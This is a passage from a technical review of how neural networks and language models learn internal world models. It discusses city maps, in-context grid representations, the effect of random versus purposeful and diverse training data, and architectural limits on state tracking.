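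The word-count explanation doesn't seem to apply here. Park sampled the cities for each problem, so which cities appear together should reveal little about where they are. The models had to learn the map from the answers.

To compare two models, Park used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, it takes the matrix of dot products between the vectors for every pair of cities, after centring. If $K$ and $L$ are the two matrices, then

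$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert},$$

where $\langle K,L\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A score of 1 means that the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and scale.

CKA between models trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48, even excluding the failed crossing task. The distance model was the least similar to the others. CKA between models trained on two tasks each was always above 0.84. The average was still about 0.85 in the later layers when Park compared only models with no task in common, so shared tasks don't explain the higher similarity. Adding a third training task increased CKA only slightly in those layers.

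Park sees this as partial support for the idea that few representations can serve many tasks, so models that learn more tasks become more alike. Every model processed 42 million examples in total, but the two-task models had two million different examples, while the single-task models had one million. Training a single-task model on two million different examples would help show whether the variety of tasks or of examples caused the convergence.

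No model learned the crossing task when trained on it alone, but adding any other task made it learnable. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the main directions of variation showed a recognisable world map without a probe.

### Adding Atlantis

If the seven-task model answers every question from one map, it should need to learn a new city's location only once. To test this, Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, together called Atlantis. Park fine-tuned the model on 100,000 problems of a single type involving these cities, along with some of its original training data, and then tested it on all seven tasks.

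Fine-tuning on angles improved the model on Atlantis problems of every type, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could answer only distance questions about Atlantis. Distances contain enough information to locate a new city, since its distances from three known cities generally fix its position on a flat map. So the model must have learned to answer the distance questions without putting the new cities on the map that its other tasks use.

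Distance problems also did harm when Park combined them with other tasks. Park assumed that fine-tuning on two tasks would work at least as well as fine-tuning on the better one alone, but of the 21 pairs, those that included distance consistently did worse. Park then trained a probe on the original cities and used it to locate Atlantis. Its errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning data included distance problems.

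When Park included Atlantis in the original training, a probe located its cities as accurately as any others, so the location of Atlantis wasn't the problem. A model whose vectors had twice as many dimensions had the same difficulty with distance, so a lack of capacity probably wasn't the cause either.

Park calls distance a "divergent" task because the model trained on it alone had the least typical arrangement of cities. Tasks that produced similar arrangements when trained alone tended to help each other during fine-tuning, though the relationship was noisy. But distance is the only divergent task behind the claim that such tasks prevent a model from adding new cities to its map, so some other property of distance may cause the problem. Park doesn't identify a mechanism.

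The experiment shows that a model's map can support accurate answers to seven kinds of question even though the model fails to add a new city to it. Probing the original model would not have revealed this. Fine-tuning the orbit model exposed a similar failure, because the model did not build on information about force that a probe could read.

### Maps formed in the prompt

A language model can also form a map without changing its parameters. Researchers put unrelated words on the squares of a grid and give the model a list of the words visited on a random walk, such as "toy ink city air". As the walk gets longer, the activations for words on neighbouring squares become more similar, until their arrangement resembles the grid. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the model does something like their word-count calculation within the prompt. Their theory predicts that the middle of a small grid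 will look right and its edges will be distorted, as they are in language models.

The model could also continue the walk by copying earlier steps, as induction heads do. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two different grids or graphs in one prompt. At intermediate mixtures, the activations represented both structures in separate directions, which copying alone wouldn't explain. Editing the activations also changed which structure the model's predictions followed. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference about the structure probably run side by side.

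A model that has formed such a map may be unable to use it for anything else. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. The models continued a walk reliably when it appeared in their own unfinished reply. They did much worse when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in a new reply, although the map in their activations was just as good.

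In a second test, the models read a walk and then several pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "two squares down". They had to apply the rule to a new word. On a four-by-four grid, they were right about 40% of the time. For the one-step rule, picking a random neighbour from the walk would score about 30%. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so those models could often work out the rule when given the map.

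Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models, which reason at length before answering. These models did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when given the coordinates. These models are all from 2025, and newer ones may do better, for instance by writing out the grid as they reason.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports a similar weakness in spatial reasoning problems. Linear probes recovered some spatial information, with a peak $R^2$ of about 0.4, and edits in the middle layers shifted the models' answers. But the information was short-lived and only weakly influenced the models' decisions.

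Solved examples in the prompt can make a model use its map more. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, repeated the rule test but first gave the model up to 32 solved examples. Each example had its own walk, rule and answer, with the words in different places on the grid, so the model couldn't copy an answer. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families. It rose even when the grid in the examples had a different shape from the one in the final question.

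A probe could tell which words were neighbours about equally well with or without the examples, so the examples didn't improve the map itself. They did change where the activations held it, shifting them nearly at right angles to the directions that had encoded the map. A probe trained on prompts with examples couldn't read the map correctly from prompts without them. Matsutani and colleagues then erased the directions that encoded the map in each kind of prompt and compared the damage with the damage from erasing random directions. The difference was larger when the prompt included examples, which suggests that the model relied on the map more. Random directions are a limited control, though, because erasing other information relevant to the task might have done as much harm.

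## Which training data favour a world model

Training sets can differ in quantity, coverage and complexity. Quantity is the number of tokens. Coverage is how many of the system's states the sequences reach, and by how many different histories. Researchers usually measure complexity by how hard the sequences are to compress.

Vafa and colleagues concluded from Othello and taxi routes that models learn a better world model from random sequences than from purposeful ones, but in both cases the random training sets were also much larger. The claim is common, and Balogh and Jelasity cite it as their reason for including random games in their chess study.

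### Random sets that were also larger

The table compares the sizes of the random and purposeful training sets in six pairs of networks. For chess, it covers the models trained by ordinary next-token prediction, and the measure of their performance is how often they failed against an opponent that moved at random.

| Random data compared with | Random sequences per purposeful one | Training that gave fewer rule violations |
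|---|---|---|
| Othello, tournament games | about 180 | random |
| Taxi, shortest paths | 31 | random |
| Taxi, noisy shortest paths | 3 | random |
| Chess, Stockfish games | 1.25 | purposeful |
| Chess, Millionbase games | 1 | purposeful |
| Chess, Lichess games | 0.6 | purposeful |

Random data did better only where there was at least three times as much of it, so quantity alone could explain all the results in the table. The gap for taxi routes is even wider when measured in tokens, with 4.7 billion for random walks and 120 million for shortest paths.

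The noisy shortest paths are the best evidence against this explanation. The network trained on them was as large as the random-walk network and processed more tokens in total, about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion. Yet Beckmann and colleagues found that its map was far worse than the random-walk network's. They also found it hardly better than the map in the much smaller shortest-path network, which had a fourteenth as many training tokens, so a large increase in purposeful data made little difference.

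Even the shortest-path data contain about 110 million directions for 9,846 streets, or over 11,000 trips along the average street. Some streets must appear much less often, but a general shortage of examples can't be why that network failed to learn most of the map.

Comparing the random walks with the noisy paths doesn't fully isolate the effect of wandering. The random walks include about three times as many different sequences, and they start from intersections chosen uniformly, while the purposeful routes follow real demand for taxis. Some of the random walks' advantage may therefore come from covering quiet parts of the city rather than from wandering. Training a network on shortest paths between uniformly chosen intersections would help separate the two effects.

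### Why chess looks different

Of two chess networks trained on 500,000 games each, the one trained on random games failed more often than the one trained on high-quality games. The networks trained on purposeful games had the advantage of starting from familiar openings. But even after 20 random opening moves, the Lichess network failed only 24.4% of its games against random play. The network trained on 10 million random games failed 67.3%, although it started from the kind of opening it had trained on. The Lichess network's games were shorter, which explains part of this gap but probably not all of it.

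Data produced in pursuit of a goal can still be varied. The Lichess and Stockfish games involve players of varying strength, so both datasets include plenty of weak moves. Tournament Othello games and shortest taxi routes are much more uniform.

Training on random chess games may also require more data than the researchers used. Random games cover a huge range of positions, and each game shows only one of the many legal moves in a position. Failures against random play fell as the number of random games rose to 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. Othello networks likewise became reliable on random games only with the full set of about 20 million.

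The results fit the idea that random data cover more of the world and take longer to learn from, but three systems are too few to confirm it.

### What purposeful sequences leave out

Balogh and Jelasity argue that next-token training on good games can't separate illegal moves from bad ones, because players make neither. The loss shows how weak the signal is. If a move has true probability $p$ and the network gives it probability $q$, with the other moves in the right proportions, the extra loss is

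$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Suppose a network wrongly treats a legal move as illegal and gives it a probability of one in a million. If the training games come from a player who picks at random among 30 legal moves, this error raises the expected loss at that position by 0.31 nats. If they come from experts who play the move once in 10,000 times because it is a blunder, the error raises the loss by only 0.00036 nats, nearly 900 times less. Training on expert games therefore does very little to correct the error.

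Changing how the chess networks chose their moves gives some support to this argument. Balogh and Jelasity usually had each network play its most probable move. When they instead sampled from the four most probable moves, the Lichess network's failure rate against random play rose from 10.7% to 24.6%, while the rate for the network trained on 10 million random games rose only from 67.3% to 70.3%. The Lichess network seems to have played legally partly because it was limited to its most probable move.

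Purposeful sequences also rarely reach the same state by different routes. If every training walk in the corridor goes straight from room 1 to room 5, each room has only one history, and the data don't show that R and RRL should have the same continuations. Similarly, the shortest-path data contain only one route for each pair of origin and destination.

The noisy data contain about ten routes per pair on average, but the network trained on them did no better on compression, perhaps because the routes were too alike. The random traffic added to a street has a mean equal to the street's length and a standard deviation equal to the square root of that length. If lengths are in metres, a 100-metre street becomes 200 metres long on average, with a standard deviation of 10 metres. This variation can change which of two nearly equal routes is shorter, but it would rarely send a taxi on a long detour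 or around a block.

Vafa and colleagues also found that the shortest-path network did worse on compression at intersections with more two-way streets. A taxi can reach such an intersection from more directions, so the network must treat more unfamiliar histories alike.

Random sequences leave gaps too. The random taxi walks rarely include positions that are both late in a ride and far from the destination, and half-full Game of Life boards contain few sparse neighbourhoods. Deliberately sampling these rare states fills the gaps more directly than adding more random data.

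### More examples or more variety

Researchers can separate quantity from variety by fixing one and changing the other. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, did this with a much simpler hidden system, a straight-line relationship between numbers. Each training sequence had up to 16 pairs $(x,y)$, where $x$ is a list of eight numbers and

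$$y=w\cdot x+\text{noise}.$$

The hidden weights $w$ stayed the same within a sequence, and each choice of $w$ counted as one task. A transformer had to predict each $y$ from the earlier pairs, and it learned by minimising squared error rather than by predicting tokens from a fixed list.

The researchers drew $w$ from a fixed set of $M$ tasks. One way to succeed is to memorise all $M$ and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs so far. This is the best possible strategy on the training tasks, but it fails on new ones. The alternative is ridge regression, which estimates any $w$ from the pairs alone:

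$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the earlier inputs, $y$ is the list of their outputs and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser. Raventós and colleagues then trained on more sequences without adding tasks. Just below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra sequences made the transformer worse on new tasks, while above it they brought the transformer closer to ridge regression.

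Above the threshold, the transformer learned the general method even though memorising would have given a lower training loss, so its inductive bias mattered as well as its objective. The threshold roughly doubled each time the length of $x$ doubled, from 8 to 16 and then 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that length.

Guo and Liu's results with cellular automata are consistent with this. Their transformers trained on 131,072 rules and did about as well on unseen rules as on those from training. But we can't infer from the threshold for regression how many rules an automaton predictor needs, and Guo and Liu did not vary the number of rules.

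### The copying task

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, prove a similar result for a task in which a shortcut and a general algorithm both fit the training data perfectly. A special trigger token appears twice in each sequence, and the network must predict that the token after its second appearance will be the same as the one after its first:

a b c **T X** d e f **T** → **X**

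The general solution is an induction head, which finds the earlier trigger and copies the token after it. The shortcut uses only positions. In training, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger, $\ell$, always equals the number between the first answer and the second trigger. The second trigger is therefore at position $2\ell+3$ and the answer is at position $\ell+2$, halfway between the first token and the second trigger. In the example, the second trigger is at position 9, so the network can copy the token at position 5.

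The test sequences break this pattern. In "a **T X** b c d e f **T**", the second trigger is again at position 9, but the answer is at position 3. The shortcut copies c from position 5.

Kawata and colleagues measure diversity by what they call the max-sum ratio. If a fraction $q_\ell$ of the training sequences has gap $\ell$, the ratio is

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

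A low ratio $R$ means high diversity. The ratio is 1 if every sequence has a gap of 3, 0.27 if the gaps are spread evenly from 3 to 8, and 0.21 if they are spread evenly from 9 to 14. Longer gaps therefore count as more diverse even when the number of different gaps stays the same.

The theorem concerns a one-layer transformer and $N$ possible trigger tokens. The trained network copies correctly on every allowed test sequence if $R$ is below one bound, and fails on some if $R$ is above another. Both bounds are proportional to $1/N$. The result holds even with unlimited training data, so in this setting more sequences can't make up for a lack of variety.

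The threshold comes from a competition between two links that form in the attention layer:

1. Attention starts out spread evenly over the sequence, so a sequence with gap $\ell$ gives each link a push of about $1/\ell$.
2. One link connects positions, for example 9 to 5. A different gap strengthens a different pair of positions, so no positional link gets a push larger than the biggest $q_\ell/\ell$.
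3. The other link connects a trigger to the token that followed it earlier. Every gap strengthens this same link, so its pushes add up to the sum of all $q_\ell/\ell$.
4. With $N$ triggers, the second link splits into $N$ separate ones, each with about $1/N$ of the strength. The positional links don't split, because they work for any trigger.

The model therefore learns the positional link when $R$ is large compared with $1/N$. Adding variety spreads the shortcut's training signal over many positions while the signal for the general algorithm stays in one place, but the shortcut remains correct on all the training data. In the taxi data, by contrast, random walks include many routes on which assuming that the taxi heads for its destination gives poor predictions.

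If the gaps are spread evenly from 1 upwards, $R$ falls so slowly that the number of different gaps must grow exponentially with $N$. Starting at longer gaps avoids this but makes the sequences longer, which takes more computation. Kawata and colleagues show that the suitable mixture that needs the least computation uses gaps from 1 to $N$, each with probability proportional to its length. For four triggers, gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the sequences.

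The experiments matched the theory. One-layer networks trained on 8,192 sequences became more accurate on unequal gaps as the range of training gaps widened, and they needed a wider range when there were more triggers. Many of their errors were ones the shortcut would produce, such as copying the token at the halfway point. A three-layer transformer with standard training showed the same trend, but the change was more gradual.

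The proof covers only one large training step for each of two sets of parameters, and the network receives the previous token at every position, so it doesn't have to learn to look it up. Copying a token is also much simpler than tracking a board. The result explains how variety can favour a general rule, but it doesn't give a threshold for Othello or chess.

### Complex automata as training data

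A training set can cover every state of a system and still be too simple to teach a network much. Zhang, Patel and colleagues studied this in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) using elementary cellular automata, which are rows of two-state cells. One of 256 possible rules determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. For each rule they studied, they trained a separate GPT-2 network to predict later rows from earlier ones.

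Their main measure of complexity was Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct substrings in a sequence. They also used Stephen Wolfram's four classes of automata: uniform, periodic, chaotic and complex.

Zhang and colleagues tested what the networks had learned by freezing them and training only new input and output layers for other tasks. The correlation between a rule's complexity and the network's later performance was 0.73 on easy puzzles about changing shapes, 0.39 on harder ones, 0.44 on predicting strong players' chess moves and 0.63 on the game Nim. Performance meant final accuracy for chess and how quickly the network reached a set accuracy for the other tasks. Shuffling the rows made learning the easy puzzles much slower, so complicated individual rows weren't enough for fast learning.

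Training on some chaotic rules, including Rules 105, 146 and 150, gave poor results on the harder puzzles and chess. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such data are too random to predict, and that the best training data lie between order and chaos. But these automata are deterministic, so the next row isn't random. Rule 150 is the XOR rule from Gray's experiments, and Rule 105 is the same rule with every outcome reversed. In both rules, changing any one cell in a neighbourhood reverses the outcome, which may make them hard to learn for a reason unrelated to randomness.

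The networks' attention is also hard to interpret. Predicting the next row requires only the current one, but networks trained on more complex rules attended more to earlier rows (a correlation of 0.66). Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of a more sophisticated solution that transfers better. But using earlier rows seems less faithful to the automaton than applying the rule to the current row. The earlier rows may have helped somewhat in predicting the edge cells, whose outer neighbours were hidden because the researchers cut the training examples from wider rows.

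### From automata to language

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained language models on sequences from automata before training them on text. Each automaton had a 12×12 grid of cells with ten possible states, and its rule was a small neural network with random parameters. Every training sequence had a new rule, so the language model had to work out the rule from the sequence. Zhang and colleagues' networks could instead store their single rule in their parameters.

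Lee and colleagues measured complexity by compressing each sequence with the program gzip and dividing its compressed size by its original size. They mostly kept sequences with a ratio above 50%.

Training on 164 million automaton tokens before text lowered the perplexity of a 3-billion-parameter model by about 6% compared with training on text alone. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average next-token loss, so this is a drop of about 0.06 in the loss. The text-only model took 1.6 times as many tokens to reach its final perplexity as the model trained on automata first. In tests on web text, starting with automaton tokens worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Reasoning improved less. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

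The best complexity for the automata depended on the text the model trained on next. Automata with gzip ratios of 30–40% helped most with computer code, which has a ratio of 32%. For web text, which has a ratio of 60–70%, the most complex automata worked best. More possible cell states didn't always help. Automata with two states kept improving the results as the amount of data grew, while the gains from those with 10 or 15 states levelled off. Dividing planetary positions into finer bins also made the underlying map harder to learn.

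Resetting the attention layers after the automaton training removed more of the benefit than resetting any other part. Compared with models with random parameters, the automaton-trained models also had 22 times as many heads that behaved like part of an induction head. This suggests they had learned to look for earlier patterns in a sequence, as the copying networks did when their data were varied enough.

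This skill could help a model build an account of a new system from its prompt, but better predictions of text don't show that it has built a faithful one. Guo and Liu's four-layer transformer was good at inferring unseen automaton rules, yet about 14% of its rollouts contained at least one mistake.

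## How model size, architecture and training objective matter

Two networks trained on the same sequences can learn different things because they differ in what they can compute and what their training rewards. This is easiest to study in a task where researchers know exactly what a network has to compute, such as tracking the order of a row of objects as they are shuffled.

### A row of shuffled objects

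Five objects, ABCDE, stand in a row, and the state is their current order. Each token is a permutation, which lists where the object in each position moves. The token 42315 moves the first object to position 4 and the fourth to position 1, so the row becomes DBCAE. The token 12534 then moves the third object to position 5, the fourth to position 3 and the fifth to position 4, which gives DBAEC.

When each token represents a shuffle, a recurrent network can apply the shuffles one at a time because it updates its memory at every token. A transformer has a fixed number of layers. If each layer applied one shuffle, a 12-layer transformer could follow only 12 shuffles.

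But a transformer can also group the tokens. The token 42315 followed by 12534 has the same effect as the single permutation 32514. If the same pair comes twice, the network can combine the first two tokens and the last two at the same time, then combine the results. Applying 32514 twice turns ABCDE into EBDCA. Four tokens take two rounds this way, and 100 tokens take seven, because each round doubles the number of tokens that a combined permutation covers.

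### Simulating an automaton in a few layers

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that this works for every finite automaton. Each token assigns a next state to every possible state, so a network can combine tokens before it has computed the current state. For example, in a corridor of five rooms, a walker moves left on L and right on R, and stays put on hitting a wall. From rooms 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, L leads to rooms 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and R leads to rooms 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. The pair LR therefore leads to rooms 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which can be worked out without the walker's position.

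For an automaton with $|Q|$ states and sequences of $T$ tokens, the proof needs a transformer with

- depth (the number of layers) proportional to $\log T$,
- an embedding dimension (the length of the vector for each token) proportional to $|Q|$, and
- an MLP width (the number of neurons in each layer's MLP) proportional to $|Q|^2$.

This is practical for five rooms but not for Othello, where 64 squares with three possible contents each allow about $3\times10^{30}$ arrangements. An Othello network has to use the structure of the game, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can.

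Many automata need even less depth. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite automaton breaks down into simple parts, much as a whole number factors into primes. If those parts are only counters that wrap around and memory cells that tokens can overwrite, a fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of any length, though the layers may have to be extremely wide. Two layers are enough for a corridor with any number of rooms, if the network has an operation that standard transformers lack. Tracking shuffles of five objects requires other kinds of parts. A fixed number of layers could do it at every length only if two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, were equal, which most researchers doubt.

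Liu and colleagues call all these solutions shortcuts because they use far fewer layers than there are steps. Unlike the turn-back rule, these shortcuts can be exact.

### Why the learned versions are brittle

Liu and colleagues tested whether training finds these solutions. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 tokens and giving the true state after every token. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every automaton, and the more complex automata needed more layers. But training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as it continued.

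The solutions often failed on unfamiliar sequences. One automaton was a switch that flips on the token 1 and ignores the token 0. A transformer can add up the 1s with attention and use an MLP to work out whether the total is odd. In training, half the tokens were 1s, so the total after 100 tokens nearly always lay between 35 and 65. The MLP could memorise which of those totals are odd and learn nothing about a total of 85. Accuracy fell when the share of 1s changed, and fell sharply on longer sequences. An LSTM, which can store whether the switch is on, stayed perfectly accurate in both tests.

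The transformer fails because it tracks a count with many values instead of a state with two. Training it to write out the state after each token, and to attend mostly to recent tokens, fixed both problems. It could then update the last state it had written, as a recurrent network does.

These networks learned from state labels, which ordinary next-token training doesn't provide. One variant came closer to next-token training because its labels showed only whether a walker was at either end of a nine-room corridor, which is roughly what the legal next tokens reveal. The transformer still reached 100% on walks like those in training. But when Liu and colleagues hid a growing share of the labels for five-object shuffles, transformers sometimes failed to learn the task while LSTMs succeeded.

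### Two algorithms for the same shuffles

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) fine-tuned small transformer language models, mostly one with 160 million parameters, on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects, with the correct order given after each shuffle. The models consistently learned one of two algorithms.

The associative algorithm groups neighbouring tokens, as in the worked example. The parity-associative algorithm first checks whether the whole sequence amounts to an odd or even number of swaps. The token 42315 takes one swap and 12534 takes two, so the total is odd, which rules out half of the 120 possible orders. The model then finds the right order among the remaining 60 by grouping tokens.

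Li and colleagues identified the algorithms by copying activations from one sequence into another and by training probes. In associative models, the stretch of the sequence that the researchers had to restore to recover the right answer grew exponentially from layer to layer, as expected from grouping. In parity models, a probe could tell from early layers whether the order was odd or even, before the order itself could be read. Both patterns are consistent with the algorithms but don't prove that the models follow them exactly.

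Both kinds of model became inaccurate on sequences much longer than those in training, but the associative models usually stayed accurate at greater lengths than the parity models. The parity models still identified odd or even correctly at lengths where they got the order wrong, so their second stage failed first.

Some models learned different algorithms even though they differed only in the order of their training examples. Architecture and starting parameters also mattered, but model size had little effect. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity algorithms. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had already trained on text and the parity algorithm if they hadn't.

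Training on another task first could also influence which algorithm a model learned. Models that first learned to predict whether a permutation was odd or even went on to learn the parity algorithm. Models first trained on next-token prediction over sequences where certain permutations tended to occur together always learned the associative one. Starting with next-token prediction on random permutations made no difference. An early rule of thumb can therefore become part of a model's final method, even when the model could have learned a more robust one.

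### Three ways to make a network bigger

Most of a transformer's parameters are in its layers. With $L$ layers and an embedding dimension of $d$, a standard design has about $12Ld^2$ of them. Doubling the depth doubles this number and doubling the embedding dimension quadruples it, so two networks of the same size can have quite different abilities. The effects of size in the earlier cases vary a lot:

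| Case | What grew | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | 1 to 8 layers | legal moves rose from about 95% to over 99% |
| Maps of cities in Llama-2 | 7 to 70 billion parameters | $R^2$ rose from 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Adding new cities to a learned map | embedding dimension doubled | no improvement |
| Unseen cellular automaton rules | 2 to 8 layers, with more parameters per layer | best average at 4 layers |
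| Random taxi walks | 88 million to 1.5 billion parameters | same compression score, more failures after detours |

Depth sets how many rounds of computation a network can perform before producing an output. Burtsev's automaton networks needed more layers to predict further ahead. In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Belinda Li suggests letting transformers use more layers on hard problems, instead of only having them write out longer reasoning.

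The embedding dimension limits how many states a network can represent distinctly. Even with 1,600 dimensions, overlap between the vectors for different intersections seems to have caused some of the large taxi network's mistakes. But the smaller network made fewer errors in tracking location, although its vectors had only about 390 dimensions by the formula above, since it also had 48 layers. Its longer training may have compensated for its smaller dimension.

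MLP width limits how many separate cases a layer can recognise. A layer with 2,048 neurons has more than enough to use a separate one for each legal-move pattern in Othello. In the switch example, the MLP has to memorise more totals as the sequences get longer.

These effects are hard to separate in the cellular automaton networks. From the smallest network to the largest, the number of layers quadrupled but the number of parameters rose 39-fold, so the networks must also have become much wider. Unreliable training also lowered the average for the largest networks.

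### A memory that can swap two values

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares architectures at a fixed size of 275 million parameters. The networks read a list of changes to some variables and predicted the variables' final values. Training lists had 8 to 256 changes, and test lists had up to 64,000. Besides transformers, the researchers trained Gated DeltaNets, which are recurrent networks with a fixed-size memory:

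| Kind of change | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Set a constant once | fails on much longer lists | perfect up to 64,000 |
| Overwrite a value | fails on much longer lists | perfect up to 64,000 |
| Add to a value | fails on much longer lists | perfect up to 64,000 |
| Swap two values | not fully learned even at training lengths | perfect at training lengths only |

On the first three tasks, transformers with rotary position embeddings kept working on sequences up to about ten times the training length, while those with no position information failed just beyond the training length.

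A Gated DeltaNet updates its memory at each token by multiplying it by $I-\beta kk^{\top}$ and then adding new content. The vector $k$, of length one, selects what to change, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. For two variables, let $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. With $\beta=2$ and $\beta=1$, the multiplier is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

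Setting $\beta = 2$ swaps the two values in a single step. Setting $\beta = 1$ replaces both with their average, which erases the difference between them. Networks that allowed $\beta$ up to 2 tracked swaps to roughly ten times the training length, whereas those that limited it to 1 failed just beyond the training length.

Transformers couldn't fully learn swaps here, although Li and colleagues' models tracked 100 shuffles. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues' models received the correct order after every shuffle, while the transformers here learned only from the final values. Liu and colleagues' transformers also struggled when state labels were rare.

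An architecture that can track swaps doesn't necessarily learn to do so from text. Language models with up to 7 billion parameters, including some that combined attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, did no better than chance on swaps at every input length. Larger models did better on overwritten values, with accuracy reaching about 90% at 7 billion parameters. Four leading models from September 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well when values were set or overwritten, but fell to chance on additions and swaps once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A model that can run code could avoid the problem by writing a short program.

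Recurrent networks also distinguished rooms better than the transformer in the walks along a line. Restricting a transformer's context may have a similar effect, since the orbit network that received only two past positions encoded the force most clearly. But a fixed-size memory does not help if the training objective rewards the wrong thing.

### When the true prefix gives the answer away

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses a path-finding task to show how this can happen. Several arms of equal length lead away from a start node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model receives all the edges in random order, then the start and the goal, and has to write out the path.

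Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 8, and the arms are 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→2→8. The answer is 7, 5, 2, 8. In next-token training, the model predicts each node from the true nodes before it, a practice called teacher forcing:

| True path so far | Next node | Simplest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | trace back from 8 to 2, then from 2 to 5 |
| 7, 5 | 2 | find the edge that starts at 5 |
| 7, 5, 2 | 8 | find the edge that starts at 2 |

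Only the first choice requires planning. The model soon learns to predict each later node by looking up a single edge, and those nodes then provide no further training signal. The remaining loss is on the first node, where guessing between two arms gives $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. A partly correct method doesn't reduce this loss, because a model that traces back from 8 to 2 and then goes wrong is still guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the model would have to find the whole backward procedure at once, which can take time exponential in the arm's length.

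Transformers and Mamba, a recurrent design, were trained on 200,000 graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of exactly the same shape, they were right about $1/d$ of the time, where $d$ is the number of arms. When forced to take a random first node, the models almost always followed that node's arm to the end, even if the goal was on another arm.

Models that wrote the path from goal to start learned the task easily because each step was then a single lookup. Another fix was to hide the true path during training and have the model predict all of its nodes from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs the models couldn't fit the training data.

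The failed models followed real edges and would pass any test of legal moves, but they had no way to choose a route to the goal. The taxi networks trained on shortest paths had the opposite problem. They could head toward a destination, but their internal map of the streets was poor. They relied on the city's layout for direction, and a graph with random node names has no layout.

### Is next-token prediction to blame?

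Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, shows that small changes make the task learnable with ordinary next-token training. One change is to let any node on the correct arm be the goal during training. In the example, the model only has to copy a goal of 5, but it must take one step back from a goal of 2 and two steps back from a goal of 8. It can therefore learn the backward procedure in stages. Training on branching trees or on arms of different lengths also worked, even though the model could still use single-edge lookups. Frydenlund concludes that models fail on the original task because it offers no easier versions to learn from.

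This is convincing evidence that next-token prediction can sometimes teach planning, but it doesn't show that planning is easy to learn this way, since every fix stopped working as the graphs grew beyond a few arms or about a dozen nodes per arm. Randomly hiding parts of the true path also helped on small graphs, but an earlier analysis, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), notes that hiding all of it did not work consistently.

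### Features that only later tokens need

Pre-caching, in which the losses on later tokens train the activations at earlier ones, helped explain how an Othello network learns to represent squares that don't affect the next move. Rofin and colleagues also measured its effect on text by training tiny language models on children's stories. Blocking the signal from later losses to earlier positions raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, more than doubling the perplexity. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about equally well with and without the block, so simple grammar didn't depend on pre-caching. But the models seemed to need pre-caching to learn how far into the original story a token came, which they began to do partway through training.

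Retraining a large model this way would cost too much, so for Google's Gemma 2 they used an estimate. They removed one feature at a time at some position $i$ and measured $d_j$, the change in the model's prediction of token $j$. The ratio

$$Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

is high if the feature mainly affects later tokens and low if it mainly affects the next one. Features related to code and other formal text were more common at both extremes. This makes sense for code, where an opening bracket may matter many tokens later.

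A high ratio doesn't mean the model is planning its next words. Rofin and colleagues also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead, and the map relied less on the features with high ratios. The model seems to store some information for later use, but most of the information that predicts its later words is information it already needs for the next one.

### Predicting several tokens at once

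Multi-token prediction rewards looking ahead more directly. At each position, the network predicts the next $K$ tokens from the same activation vector $h_t$, with the loss

$$L=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x_{t+k}\mid h_t).$$

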